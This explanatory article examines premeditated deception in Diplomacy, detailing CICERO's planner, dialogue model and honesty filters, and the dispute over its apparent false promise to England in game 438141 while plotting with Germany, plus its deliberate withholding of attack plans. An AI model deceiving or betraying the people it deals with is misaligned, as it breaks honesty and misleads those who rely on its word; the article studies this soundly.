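# Premeditated Deception by AI Agents Playing Diplomacy

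## What is Diplomacy, and why do its players lie?

Diplomacy is a board game of alliance and conquest that Allan Calhamer designed in the 1950s. Seven players each command one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. They negotiate in private, then write their moves in secret and reveal them all at once. No rule requires them to keep their promises. AI researchers took up the game because a program that plays it well has to negotiate as well as calculate, and in 2022 Meta presented CICERO, an agent that negotiated in English with human players. Premeditated deception means getting someone to act on a commitment that the speaker already plans to break. Diplomacy is well suited to studying it because online games record every message and the orders that followed, so an observer can compare the two.

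### The rules

The map divides Europe into provinces and sea areas, and 34 of the provinces are supply centres. A power may keep one unit, an army or a fleet, for each supply centre it controls. Russia starts with four centres and every other power with three, which leaves twelve unowned. A player who controls 18 centres wins. If nobody reaches 18, the surviving players can agree to a draw.

Each game year has a Spring turn and a Fall turn, and both begin with negotiation. Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023) allows players to say anything they wish at this stage, and even written agreements are not binding. Players call this form of the game full-press Diplomacy, and the form without messages no-press. The only chance event is the draw for countries at the start.

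A unit can hold its ground, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit. Fleets can also carry armies across water. Every unit has a strength of one, and a province has room for only one unit. When two equal forces try to enter the same province, both stay where they were, which players call a bounce. An attacker who only equals the defender also fails. Support breaks the tie. A supporting unit gives up its own move and adds one to the strength of another unit's order, provided it could itself have moved into the province in question. The support has to match the order, and a liar can exploit the fact that a unit trying to move away cannot receive support for staying put.

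Suppose France has armies in Burgundy and Paris, Germany has armies in Ruhr and Munich, and a lone English army holds Belgium, which is a supply centre. Germany asks France to attack Belgium from Burgundy and promises to support the attack from Ruhr. If Germany keeps its word, France attacks with a strength of two against one and takes Belgium. Instead, Germany orders its army in Ruhr into Burgundy, with support from Munich. The French army attacks Belgium alone, one against one, and fails. It therefore remains in Burgundy, where the German attack, with a strength of two, dislodges it.

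If France had doubted the offer, its army in Burgundy could have held with support from Paris, because the defender keeps the province when strength is tied at two against two. Germany took Burgundy by persuading France to issue a move order, which ruled out that support. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, in which Italy told France that the Italian army in Tyrolia would go to Munich. France believed it and lost Burgundy to Germany, then Marseilles, a home supply centre. France could have defended Burgundy if it had recognised the lie.

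They also put the logic of such an offer into three quantities. Write V for the future success a player can expect, given what France does and then what Germany does:

- Bait = V for France (follow the proposal, Germany keeps its word) − V for France (own plan, Germany keeps its word)
- Switch = V for France (follow, Germany keeps its word) − V for France (follow, Germany betrays)
- Edge = V for Germany (France follows, Germany betrays) − V for Germany (France keeps to its own plan, Germany betrays)

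In the example, the bait is Belgium. The switch is the difference between gaining Belgium and losing Burgundy, and the edge is how much more Germany gets from an undefended Burgundy than from a defended one. When all three are large, the offer is tempting, trusting it is very harmful, and Germany gains a lot by breaking it.

### Why alliances form, and why they end

A lone unit cannot dislodge another lone unit, so a player with three units needs help almost at once. The easiest ally to find is a neighbour who also wants a third power carved up. For the first few turns, allies can share out the twelve neutral centres without hurting each other. Calhamer (1975), in *Introduction to Diplomacy*, puts the average holding after that at about five centres, and from then on players can grow only by taking centres from one another. A player with five who wants 18 needs thirteen more, and both allies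 can work out that some of those will usually belong to the other.

Calhamer still thought breakable alliances were better than none, since other players will keep some of them, and a player without any looks suspicious and invites a pre-emptive attack. Some players accept every proposal, even conflicting ones, and decide which to honour only when they write their orders. Refusing an offer encourages the other player to look for a partner elsewhere, quite possibly against the one who refused.

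Players call an attack on an ally, or on someone promised peace, a stab. Calhamer advised stabbing rarely, never for a single unit, and only when the attack is heavy enough to prevent retaliation. He favoured the Fall turn for attacks that can capture centres at once, because centres change hands only after Fall.

Players have practical reasons to limit their lying. A betrayed player who survives still has units, a grievance and five other players to talk to. Renegade Game Studios' *Quick Start Rules* warns newcomers that a player who lies consistently will end up without willing allies, and so with less support for their units than opponents who work together. Calhamer noticed a harsher penalty late in the game, when players who expect to lose anyway tend to turn on whoever they think has been the most treacherous. Reliable players make useful allies because a partner who trusts them can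 leave the shared border unguarded and send every unit to the front, though Calhamer adds that such loyal players may let a neighbour grow strong enough to conquer them.

Two neighbours can make a deal that needs little trust by agreeing on a demilitarised zone (DMZ), a province that both keep their units out of. Germany and Russia often do this with Silesia, Prussia, Livonia and the Baltic Sea. None of the four is a supply centre, so a player who breaks the deal by entering one captures nothing on the first move, and the other player has time to respond. Calhamer called such deals self-enforcing and found that they tend to last.

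Players risk less by lying when they have less time left to deal with each other. In Calhamer's view, a leader close to 18 centres has nothing real to offer the others and "may as well offer anything". A large power about to eliminate a small one also risks little by lying, since the small power will soon be out of the game and unable to complain.

### Lies, stabs and broken commitments

Players use "lie" and "stab" loosely, and the argument over whether a program deceived anyone depends on keeping several things separate.

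| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stab | An attack on an ally, or on someone promised peace | Germany invades Burgundy while allied with France |
| Broken commitment | A stated move that is missing from the speaker's final orders, whatever the reason | Germany agrees to support France into Belgium, and its orders contain no such support |
| Lie | A statement the speaker takes to be false, made so that the listener will believe it | Germany tells France that Italy is about to attack Marseilles, having heard nothing of the kind |
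| Premeditated deception | A commitment the speaker already plans not to keep, made so that the listener acts on it | Germany offers support into Belgium after settling on the attack on Burgundy |
| Change of mind | Dropping a plan that was real when the speaker stated it | Germany means to help, then needs the army in Ruhr to defend Holland |
| Withholding | Keeping back something the listener would want to know | Germany learns that Italy really will attack Marseilles, and does not tell France |

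The definition of a lie follows the one that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) calls traditional. A speaker lies if they make a statement, believe it is false, address it to someone and intend that person to believe it. The statement does not have to be false. For a promise, the relevant belief is about the speaker's own plan at the time of speaking.

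*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) defines a broken commitment as a value of 1 if the action a player committed to is missing from that player's final orders, and 0 otherwise. Agreeing to another player's proposal counts as committing to it. The definition doesn't depend on what the player believed. This makes it attractive to researchers, because anyone with the messages and the orders can compute it, but it doesn't show why the order is missing.

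A player may break a promise by accident, because under the rules a legal order stands even if the player wrote it by mistake. But a player who later claims to have written the wrong order may be lying to cover a deliberate betrayal. A player can also lie and still keep the promise, as when Germany promises support while planning to attack, then changes its mind and sends the support.

Players can also deceive without making a false statement. Suppose France asks whether Germany is working with England, and Germany replies that England has been slow to answer letters all year. The reply may be true even if Germany has a deal with England. Philosophers call misleading someone with a true statement paltering, and on the traditional definition it is not a lie. Silence is not a lie either, since a lie requires a statement. Wongkamjan and colleagues mention top Diplomacy players who deceive on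 purpose without saying anything outright untrue.

Changes of mind are the hardest cases to classify. They give an example in which Germany agrees with England to move to Sweden, then sends the unit to Denmark to hold off France and never tells England. They count this as deception even if Germany had no deceptive intent, because England may act on the abandoned agreement. This use of the word is broader than the traditional definition of lying supports, and it merges withholding with lying, which are better kept apart. Germany's original message was sincere. If there was still time to write after the plan changed, Germany's silence was withholding. If England asked again and Germany said that Sweden was still on, that was a lie. The final orders are identical in every version, so the classification depends on when the plan changed and what Germany wrote afterwards.

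Some players agree with everyone and decide later what to do. When they make a promise, they don't yet believe it is true or false. The traditional definition of lying doesn't cover this, because it requires the speaker to believe the statement is false. Another wording in the same encyclopedia entry would cover it, because it requires only that the speaker *not believe* the statement.

### How much do people lie?

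Two studies of human players provide a baseline, one based on what players did and the other on what they admitted. The first, *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015), used 249 online games with about 145,000 messages. It identified friendships from players' orders, requiring at least two consecutive, reciprocated acts of support that spanned at least three seasons. A friendship counted as betrayed if it ended in at least two hostile acts, and the player who struck first was the betrayer. The study matched each betrayal with a lasting friendship of similar length from a similar point in a game, and used only messages from before the last friendly act, when the victim still suspected nothing.

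Friendships were about five times as likely to turn into enmity as enmities were to turn into friendship. Friendships had a 35 per cent chance of ending after two seasons of mutual help and a 23 per cent chance after ten or more. Before the break, the future betrayer wrote more positively than players in the matched friendships and used fewer words about future plans than the victim. In one exchange, Germany laid out a joint campaign. Austria answered "Sounds like a perfect plan!", thanked Germany, and then invaded German territory.

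These signals are weak. A classifier that used them could tell seasons of friendships that ended in betrayal from seasons of friendships that lasted 57 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent for chance. Niculae and colleagues point out that this beats the victims, who were at chance, but the victims' score follows from the sample, which includes only people who were still helping their betrayer. The orders also cannot show when Austria decided to attack. As a break approached, betrayers became less polite and victims made more requests, and Niculae and colleagues offer two possible explanations for such shifts. The betrayer may have planned the attack and managed their tone accordingly, which would be premeditated deception, or they may have meant to stay in the alliance and changed their mind because the victim's demands wore them out.

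Asking players whether they are lying gets closer to their intent. *It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov et al., 2020) collected twelve games in which players labelled their own messages as truths or lies, with a lie defined as a statement the sender knows is false and makes in order to deceive. The players marked 842 of 17,289 messages as lies, just under 5 per cent. In two of these lies, Russia tells Turkey where two of its armies will go and asks for support. Turkey truthfully agrees to help. Because the labels depend on what the sender knew, a promise that the sender meant but later abandoned should count as true. The labels also depend on players being honest with the researchers. Later work used a looser version of this labelling in games against CICERO.

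Wongkamjan and colleagues sorted these lies by type in their 2025 paper. The largest named group was deceptive moves, as in the Burgundy example, with 286 messages. Feigned loyalty accounted for 28, false excuses for 27 and withheld information for 24, with 459 under "other". (The printed categories add up to 824, not 842.) Lies about moves made up less than 1.7 per cent of all messages.

That figure makes promises in Diplomacy look safer than they are, because much of the talk contains no promise. Wongkamjan and colleagues annotated 8,878 utterances from the same games for their 2024 paper, and 4,412 expressed no intention about moves. Experts had written out the moves under negotiation for 344 messages, and players had marked 59 of those (17 per cent) as lies. The 344 are not a random sample, but they roughly suggest that a message proposing actual moves is a good deal more likely to be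 a lie than the average message.

Such lies are hard to pick out from the wording. Wongkamjan and colleagues gave a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, the board, the message and a forecast of the sender's orders, and it flagged nearly half of all messages as deceptive. They also computed the bait, switch and edge values using CICERO's estimates of who was likely to do well. A classifier that combined these values with the text was right in 95 per cent of the cases it flagged, though that figure doesn't reflect the lies it missed.

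## How did CICERO decide what to say?

CICERO planned a list of orders before it wrote anything, and that plan shaped the text. Researchers who study human players have to infer such plans from orders or ask the players to admit them. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), published in *Science*, describes the system. The same team's supplement (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) gives most of the settings and thresholds.

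CICERO combined a planner, a language model and a set of filters. The planner predicted every player's moves and picked CICERO's own. It then gave the language model an intent, which is a set of moves for CICERO and the player receiving the message. The language model turned the intent into a message. If the intent had CICERO moving into Bulgaria with the other player's support, the message might be "Could you support me into BUL in return?" The filters threw out messages that looked wrong or unwise.

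### Learning to write from human games

The website webDiplomacy gave Meta the records of 125,261 games, of which 40,408 contained dialogue, about 12.9 million messages. Meta started with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters, already trained on internet text, and trained it further to predict the next message a player would send. For each message, the model received the sender's conversations with the other six players, the board, recent orders and the sender's skill rating from 1 to 5. During play, Meta always set the rating to 5 so the model would imitate strong players.

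A model with only this training writes what a typical player would write in that position, regardless of what the program is about to do. The team therefore added the intent behind each message as an input. During games, they could give the model CICERO's plan and get a message that matched it.

CICERO's developers defined a message's intent as the moves that the sender and recipient would most likely make, this turn and over the next few, if nobody wrote anything more. Human players had left no record of their intents, so the team had to infer them. It couldn't simply use the orders that the two players eventually submitted, because the sender may have been lying or later messages may have changed the sender's plan. Suppose Germany promises to support France's move into Belgium and then attacks Burgundy. Pairing that promise with Germany's final orders would teach the model to offer support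 when it is about to attack.

The team trained a separate model to predict orders from the conversation and the board, and used its predictions as labels. To deal with changes of plan, they hid everything after the message being labelled and added invented closing lines in which both players wrote "I've entered those orders." To deal with lies, they trained the labelling model on a "truthful" subset of the data.

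Nobody had marked the lies in these games, so the team looked for turns that were likely to provoke a complaint. They used a dialogue model to estimate how probable it was that a player would begin the next turn with a message like "you lied to me last turn". The lie score of a turn was:

L = max over pairs of players (i, j) of Σ P(i sends m to j at the start of the next turn)

The sum runs over a list of such complaints, m. A high score means that at least one player had good reason to accuse another. The team removed the 5 per cent of turns with the highest scores.

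They then checked the labels against 194 messages they had labelled by hand. The basic labelling model recovered the right orders 77 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 87 per cent when they started from a model already trained on Diplomacy dialogue, to 93 per cent with the invented closing lines, and to 97 per cent with the truthful subset.

"Truthful" has a limited meaning here. The team removed suspect turns from the labelling model's training data, but the model that wrote CICERO's messages still learned from human lies, with different labels. Germany's false offer was now labelled with an intent in which Germany does support France into Belgium, because that is what the words suggest. The writing model therefore learned to make such offers when the plan contained the support. The filtering was also imperfect, since a lie that nobody noticed, or that did too little harm to complain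 about, would get a low lie score and stay in the labelling model's data.

### Predicting everyone's moves

The planner began with another imitation model, which predicted all seven players' orders from the board and CICERO's own conversations. For each player, the model listed possible orders and their probabilities. The team called this output the anchor policy.

An agent that followed this model would be easy to fool. Meta AI's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), gives the example of a player who writes, "I'm glad we agreed that you will move your unit out of Paris!" People usually write this after a real agreement, so the imitation model may move the unit out even if nobody agreed to anything. Brown and colleagues measured a similar case. The model first gave a 94 per cent probability to England convoying an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to convoy the army to Belgium,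 though England had never agreed to this, and the model gave 85 per cent to Belgium.

The team's remedy was piKL, an algorithm from Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. It treats each player as someone who tries to do well without straying too far from what people normally do. Player i chooses a policy to maximise

U_i = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ · D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)

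- π_i is player i's policy, and π_−i stands for the policies of all the other players.
- u_i is the value player i can expect, as a share of the final score. Seven equal players would each get 1/7, or about 0.143.
- τ_i is the anchor policy, the imitation model's prediction for player i.
- D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π_i(a) · log(π_i(a)/τ_i(a)), summed over the possible orders a. It is zero when the two policies match and grows as they move apart.
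- λ is the anchor strength, which sets the price of departing from the anchor.

If the other players' policies are fixed, the best policy gives each set of orders a probability proportional to τ_i(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the expected value of those orders. But every player's best policy depends on everyone else's, so piKL repeats the calculation many times and averages the results.

Invented numbers can show the effect of λ in the earlier example, where Germany promises CICERO, playing France, support into Belgium. Based on the conversation, the anchor policy gives an 80 per cent chance that Germany will send the support and a 20 per cent chance that it will attack Burgundy. Supporting is worth 0.15 to Germany and attacking is worth 0.20. With λ at 0.3, piKL predicts a 23 per cent chance of an attack, slightly above the anchor. The chance rises to 57 per cent at 0.03 and 97 per cent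 at 0.01. The smaller λ is, the less the prediction depends on the conversation and the more it depends on what each move is worth to Germany.

When CICERO predicted what other people would do, it drew λ at random from six values between 0.001 and 0.3 on each round of the calculation. In this example, that gives an average chance of attack of about 68 per cent. The real program also adjusted λ for how volatile the position was. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) suggest thinking of each λ as a type of player. The random draw then represents uncertainty about which type one is facing.

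Jacob and colleagues had already tested the method in Diplomacy without messages. With λ at 0.1, it predicted human orders about as accurately as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as high. With λ at 0.001, it scored about 5 per cent higher than a planner that was not anchored to human play, and predicted human orders more accurately.

The values in the formula came from a separate model trained by playing against itself while staying close to human play. Its inputs were the board and recent orders, but no messages. A stab shows up in the orders, so the model could in principle account for the retaliation that tends to follow one, but it could not account for whether the attacker had promised peace.

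Conversations in Diplomacy are private, so the planner couldn't assume that every player knew about every agreement. If CICERO and Germany agree to attack England, a forecast in which England reacts to the agreement would be useless. CICERO therefore ran piKL separately with each of the other six players, using only its conversation with that player. It then merged the six forecasts, correcting for the other players' ability to coordinate privately too.

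Finally, CICERO chose its own orders. It picked the set a with the highest total of

u_i(a, π_−i) + λ · log τ_i(a), with λ = 0.003

The second term rewards orders that a person would be likely to give after the same conversation, so it indirectly rewards keeping promises, but the reward is small. Suppose CICERO is Germany and has promised the support, and the anchor makes keeping the promise four times as likely as attacking. CICERO will still attack if attacking is worth about 0.004 more, which is less than half a percentage point of the final score. Even at odds of 99 to one, a gain of 0.014 would be enough. Brown and colleagues say that the term made CICERO prefer consistency with the dialogue when several options had similar values.

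CICERO thus expected other players to stick more closely to their conversations than it did. Bakhtin and colleagues say they wanted to let it deviate when the most human-like move was a poor one. No part of the formula counts promises or penalises breaking them.

### From plan to message

Once CICERO had a plan, a scheduling model decided whether it should write to anyone. The model was trained on when people send messages, and it used the board and the conversation so far, but not the plan. The team found that CICERO wrote too little and added two rules. At the start of each turn, CICERO would try to write to every player during the first two years, and after that to any player with whom its initial plan involved cooperation, such as a support order or a joint attack. No similar rule made CICERO write to a player it was about to attack or one whose deal it had just dropped.

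CICERO then assembled the intent. For its own moves that turn, it always used the orders it planned to submit. Bakhtin and colleagues say this choice maximises honesty and makes coordination easier, at the risk of revealing an attack to its target.

The recipient's half of the intent is closer to a proposal. CICERO listed the moves that the planner rated as reasonably likely for the recipient and that a person might plausibly bring up at that point in the conversation. Each move had to be at least a tenth as likely as the most likely one on both counts. From that list, CICERO chose the move that was best for CICERO, without considering its value to the recipient. The proposal would often suit both sides anyway, because the planner gives weight to moves that benefit the recipient.

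CICERO took its moves for later turns from a model of human intents, without planning them. A promise like "I'll support you into Belgium" referred to orders that CICERO meant to submit within minutes, but "I'll help you into Munich next year" referred to something a human player might plausibly do next year. A promise about a later turn could therefore be consistent with CICERO's intent without corresponding to any plan.

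The language model then wrote several candidate messages based on the intent, the board and the conversation. In one example, CICERO plays France and is stuck in a fight with England that both would do better to end. It writes, "Do you want to call this fight off?" and suggests that England focus on Russia while France deals with Italy.

### The filters

Before a message went out, it had to pass a series of checks.

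| Filter | What it blocked | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense classifiers | Messages that any of 16 classifiers marked as garbled or mistaken | 53% of messages in live games |
| Intent correspondence | Messages that made CICERO's planned orders look less likely | 19% of messages in live games |
| Value | Messages likely to make the recipient act in ways that hurt CICERO | Applied in roughly 15% of cases, removing three of eight candidates |
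| Short messages | Very short openings, and one very short message after another | 10% of a sample of 1,330 drafts |
| Repetition | Exact repeats within a turn | 3.8% of the sample |
| Ungrounded topics | About 100 words and phrases such as "timezone" and "internet" | 0.8% of the sample |
| Offensive language | Insults and rude phrases from word lists | 0.3% of the sample |

A further set of rules caught web addresses, names and formatting errors, about 1 per cent of the sample.

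The team trained the nonsense classifiers to tell real human messages from corrupted ones. They made the corrupted ones by swapping the names of provinces or countries, deleting parts of the preceding conversation, or having a weaker model fill in missing words without seeing the board. Some classifiers specialised in detecting wrong numbers, misplaced negatives or bad explanations. Together, the classifiers caught 83 per cent of the nonsense in a test set of 362 messages.

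The filter on ungrounded topics was for invented small talk. Human players chat about their lives, earlier games and trouble with the website, so the model did the same, though it had no personal life or earlier games to talk about. A list of banned words could catch only some of these inventions.

Intent correspondence was the check that came closest to detecting lies in CICERO's own messages. CICERO estimated how likely its planned orders would seem to someone reading the conversation, first without the new message and then with it. If the message lowered that probability by more than 0.005, CICERO dropped it. For example, if CICERO is playing Germany and plans to attack Burgundy, the check should block an offer to support a move into Belgium, because the offer makes the attack look less likely.

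The check was far from perfect. The team tuned it on 1,013 messages, only 20 of which experts had marked as contradicting the plan. It caught 13 of those 20 (65 per cent) and also removed 24 per cent of the messages that were fine. In December 2022, a team member answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official said the check removed "the most egregious cases".

The value filter was meant to block messages that would hurt CICERO by revealing its plans. The language model worked from CICERO's real plan, so its messages could give that plan away. Telling France about an attack on Burgundy, for example, would let France defend. Brown and colleagues compare this to announcing in Rock-Paper-Scissors that you are about to play Rock.

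CICERO tested up to eight candidate messages as follows:

1. It added the candidate to the conversation, as if it had already sent it.
2. It reran the imitation model and piKL to predict what the recipient would do after reading it.
3. It calculated how well its own planned orders would do against that prediction, and gave the message that value.
4. If the best and worst candidates differed by at least 0.007 of the final score, or by a factor of at least 1.1, it removed the bottom three and chose at random from the rest.

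In this calculation, the recipient reacts to the message but does not know CICERO's plan, as in a real game. Experts compared pairs of messages, one that the filter had kept and one that it had removed. When they preferred one, they chose the kept message 62 per cent of the time.

If CICERO played Germany and planned to attack Burgundy, a message telling France about the attack would score badly, because France would respond by defending. A remark about England would not change France's plans and would score better. An offer to support France into Belgium might score best, because it would lead France to order its army there and leave Burgundy open. The value filter would not remove that offer, since it ranks messages by their effect on the recipient, regardless of whether they are true. Only the link between intent and text and the imperfect correspondence check could prevent CICERO from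 sending it.

When everything worked, CICERO said nothing about the attack it was planning. Noam Brown, one of the lead researchers, said in the Reddit session that CICERO always gave the language model the action it intended to take, but might "strategically withhold details of its plans" from a player it was going to attack. By the earlier definitions, CICERO's designers tried to prevent it from lying but built it to withhold information.

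### Reply, new plan, orders

CICERO recalculated its intents whenever it sent or received a message. In the example from Bakhtin and colleagues, its offer to end the fight with England can lead to three outcomes, depending on the reply.

If England agrees to leave the English Channel, CICERO predicts an 85 per cent chance that the English fleet will withdraw. It pulls its own fleet back as agreed and starts moving armies away from the coast. If England replies that it can't trust France after fighting all game, CICERO predicts an attack with about 90 per cent probability, keeps its armies on the coast and attacks Edinburgh. If England agrees but also asks France to vacate Kiel and Holland, the planner rejects vacating them as too dangerous, so CICERO withdraws the fleet and leaves the armies where they are.

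England's reply changed the anchor policy, and piKL then calculated whether England would gain by doing something else. CICERO did this without ever classifying the reply as honest or dishonest.

At the end of each turn, CICERO submitted its most recent plan without checking its earlier messages for promises the plan would break. Those promises affected the orders only through the anchor policy, at the low weight described above. If a late message from Germany made a different plan more attractive, CICERO could switch to it without retracting an agreement with England.

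The league's five-minute turns made this more likely. Writing a message took 10 to 30 seconds, so the team gave each of the six conversations its own machine and used another to update the orders. The machine writing to England would restart if England sent a message, but not if Germany did. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that messages could therefore be slightly behind the other conversations. CICERO could tell England something that matched the plan on one machine while another machine was already using a newer plan.

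### Did the text follow the plan?

To test how much the intents controlled the text, two expert players judged unfiltered messages from three versions of the dialogue model in 126 game situations. One version received only the conversation, the second also received the board, and the full version received the intent as well.

| Version | Fits the board | Fits the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
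| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| With the board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| With the board and intent (CICERO) | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Adding the intent cut the share of messages that conflicted with the plan from 17 to 7 per cent. Even the model without either input wrote messages consistent with the plan 76 per cent of the time, presumably because many messages contain too little to contradict any plan. The experts were members of the team and had picked the situations for being interesting, although they didn't know which version had written which message. They compared each message with the plan at the time it was written, so the 93 per cent consistency rate doesn't measure how many promises CICERO kept.

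There is less evidence that intents helped CICERO win. In simulated games against six copies of an agent that simply imitated people, CICERO scored 32.0 per cent, and a version with no intents and no filters scored 35.5 per cent. Brown and colleagues attribute such results to a weakness of the imitation agents, which responded more to the number of friendly messages than to their content. Against six copies of CICERO itself, the version without intents scored 14.5 per cent, about the one-seventh share expected if all seven players were equally strong. Wongkamjan and colleagues later found that CICERO still won after they removed some of its ability to communicate.

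Talking to other players affected CICERO's moves. The team compared CICERO's final orders in league games with the orders it would have given at the start of each turn, before any messages. The final orders contained 2.6 coordinated supports per game, meaning that CICERO supported a move another player actually made, or another player supported a move CICERO actually made. The earlier orders would have produced 2.1, and human players in the same games had 3.5.

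### What the design left out

Bakhtin and colleagues state that CICERO reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions, and did not model how its messages might affect relationships over a whole game. It therefore could not work out that breaking a promise now would lose it an ally in two years, or plan to win someone's trust over several years in order to exploit it at the end. Any deception it planned would have had to fit within a single turn.

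Members of the team said in the MetaAI_Official session that CICERO's models usually received only the last few turns of conversation. A promise from earlier in the game could be missing from that input, and then it had no effect even on the anchor policy.

The team also reported trouble with hostile plans. People rarely warn a player they are about to attack, so the training data contained few messages in which the sender was honest about a hostile plan. When CICERO planned an attack and wrote to its target, the language model therefore received an input unlike most of its training data, and its output was harder to predict. This made the link between plan and text least reliable in conversations where a player had the most reason to lie.

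Intents also covered only the moves of CICERO and the player it was writing to. If CICERO told France that Italy was about to attack, or gave a reason for one of its own moves, the intent contained nothing that the statement could match or contradict. The team considered adding other players' moves and the tone of a message, but such intents are harder to label and harder for a planner to choose.

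Some failures had no strategic purpose. In a test game against one of the researchers, CICERO played Austria and asked Italy to move an army from Apulia to Venice. Later in the conversation, it wrote that it was "not a fan of the move to Venice". Italy pointed out that Austria had suggested the move.

### The league

CICERO played 40 games in an online league on webDiplomacy between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Members of the Diplomacy community designed the league, and both beginners and experienced tournament players took part. Games stopped after the 1908 game year. Each player's score was the square of their supply centre count, divided by the sum of all seven players' squared counts. CICERO sent 5,277 messages, about 130 per game.

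CICERO's average score was 25.8 per cent, 1.8 times the 14.3 per cent that each of the seven players would get from an equal split. Bakhtin and colleagues stress that it was more than double the 12.4 per cent average of its 82 opponents. That comparison is less fair because the scores in a game add up to 100 per cent, so any player who takes 25.8 per cent leaves an average of 12.4 per cent for the other six.

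The paper also reports that CICERO ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game. The supplement's table of scores places it fourth of these 46 players. It was second of the 19 who played at least five games, and tenth of all 83, behind several people who had one very good game. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants, in which the league ranked players by their best three results. CICERO played strongly against a mixed field, in a fast format that gave opponents little time to question odd messages. Bakhtin and colleagues thought that longer negotiations would be harder for it. They also described its dialogue as "largely honest and helpful", which other researchers later disputed, citing the game transcripts.

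CICERO's opponents did not know it was in their game. Nobody told them, and players could not see one another's usernames, although webDiplomacy tells its users that the site takes part in AI research and that some game modes include AI players. Brown and colleagues say they did not tell participants because they wanted to find out whether CICERO could pass as human and feared that people would treat a known bot differently. In their earlier experiments without messages, some players had tried to identify the agent so they could attack it.

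After the study, the team told all participants that they had played against an AI and asked for permission to publish their conversations. No message sent during the games suggested that anyone had noticed, though one player said in a chat after a game that one of CICERO's accounts might be a bot.

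## Did CICERO plan to deceive, or did it change its mind?

Meta's developers and their critics mostly agree about what CICERO wrote but disagree about what it was planning at the time. Meta says CICERO's messages matched its plans when it sent them, and that it broke promises only because those plans later changed. A group of researchers who read the game logs in 2023 concluded that CICERO had made at least one promise it never meant to keep.

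### Meta's claim

Near the end of their *Science* article, published online in November 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that dishonesty is common in Diplomacy. They said they had nevertheless reached human-level play by using the planner to control CICERO's dialogue "to be largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners".

The word "largely" allows exceptions, and the sentence describes a method more than a result. Bakhtin and colleagues did not count how many promises CICERO made and how many it kept. In the next paragraph, they conceded that CICERO "occasionally sent messages that contained grounding errors, contradicted its plans" or were strategically poor. They treated these messages as mistakes and suspected that they had not led other players to identify CICERO as an AI because turns were short and people sometimes make similar mistakes.

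Mike Lewis, one of the article's corresponding authors, made the stronger claim on Twitter that the team had designed CICERO to "never intentionally backstab". He said that its messages matched what it planned to do at the time, but that it sometimes changed its mind.

Lewis's version is easier to test. If it is right, every promise was true when CICERO made it, and any stab must have followed a change of plan. But Lewis did not say that CICERO would keep its promises or tell anyone when it dropped one.

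### The charge

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than a dozen AI systems that they believed had learned to deceive in *AI Deception*, which they posted in August 2023 and the journal *Patterns* published in May 2024. Peter Park worked at MIT, and several of his co-authors worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. The team went through the transcripts of CICERO's games and reported many deceptions that the *Science* article had not mentioned. In an online summary of the paper, they said that Meta's claims to have trained an honest system "are false".

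They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than the truth. A system can meet this definition without having beliefs or goals. They argue that the important question for managing risk is whether people would call the same behaviour deceptive in a human.

For promises, they set two conditions:

1. The commitment must be honest when the speaker makes it.
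2. The speaker must then keep it.

Anyone with the messages and the orders can check the second condition. The first concerns what the speaker planned when speaking, as does Park and colleagues' most serious accusation, that CICERO gave a commitment "that it never intended to keep". Their behavioural definition doesn't help them show this, because they need evidence of what CICERO was planning. It is hard to say what such evidence would look like for most AI systems, but CICERO, unusually, kept its plan as an explicit list of orders.

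The second condition is too strict as a test of honesty, because an honest player can drop a promise if they say so while it still matters. Suppose Germany promises to support France into Belgium, then learns that England is about to attack Holland and immediately tells France that the army has to stay home. Germany has not kept its commitment, but it has deceived nobody, and France still has time to change its orders. Park and colleagues partly allow for this by calling a breach of the second condition "betrayal" and a breach of the first "premeditated deception".

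### The promise to England

Their main exhibit comes from game 438141, in which CICERO played France against human opponents. It consists of selected messages between France and two neighbours:

1. France asks Germany which of them should advance on the North Sea, and the two settle on an invasion.
2. France tells England that it will defend England if anyone invades the North Sea.
3. Once England believes this, France goes back to Germany and tells it to move in. France adds that England thinks it has French support.

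The North Sea borders the supply centres of London and Edinburgh, so an enemy fleet there threatens both. Suppose England has a fleet in the North Sea and Germany attacks it with a strength of two. With French support, the fleet also has a strength of two and stays, but without it the attack dislodges the fleet. England could have supported the fleet with another of its own units, but a player who trusts France has a reason to send that unit elsewhere.

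Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind cannot explain this exchange, because CICERO planned with Germany to betray England before it allied with England. If a human player plotted against a neighbour, reassured the neighbour, and then told the fellow plotter that the neighbour had been fooled, most people would conclude from the order of the messages that the reassurance was a lie.

France went on to win, with more than twice as many centres as the runner-up when the game was scored. Park and colleagues say that repeated deception helped it win. It may have, but one game isn't enough evidence, because CICERO was also a strong tactical player and won games in other ways.

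### Could the plan have changed twice?

The defence has to claim that CICERO changed its plan twice, first from helping Germany to supporting England, at which point it said so, and then back again. This would be hard to believe of a person, but it is less far-fetched for CICERO because it recalculated its plan every time it sent or received a message, and a five-minute turn could contain many messages.

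CICERO's small bonus for orders that fitted its conversations makes such reversals more likely, because the bonus decided between options of similar value. Suppose CICERO is playing France and could use a fleet to support either England or Germany, with about equal benefit. A friendly exchange with England would shift the plan towards supporting England, and the next exchange with Germany could shift it back. CICERO would then have promised the same fleet to both countries, though each promise matched its plan when it was sent.

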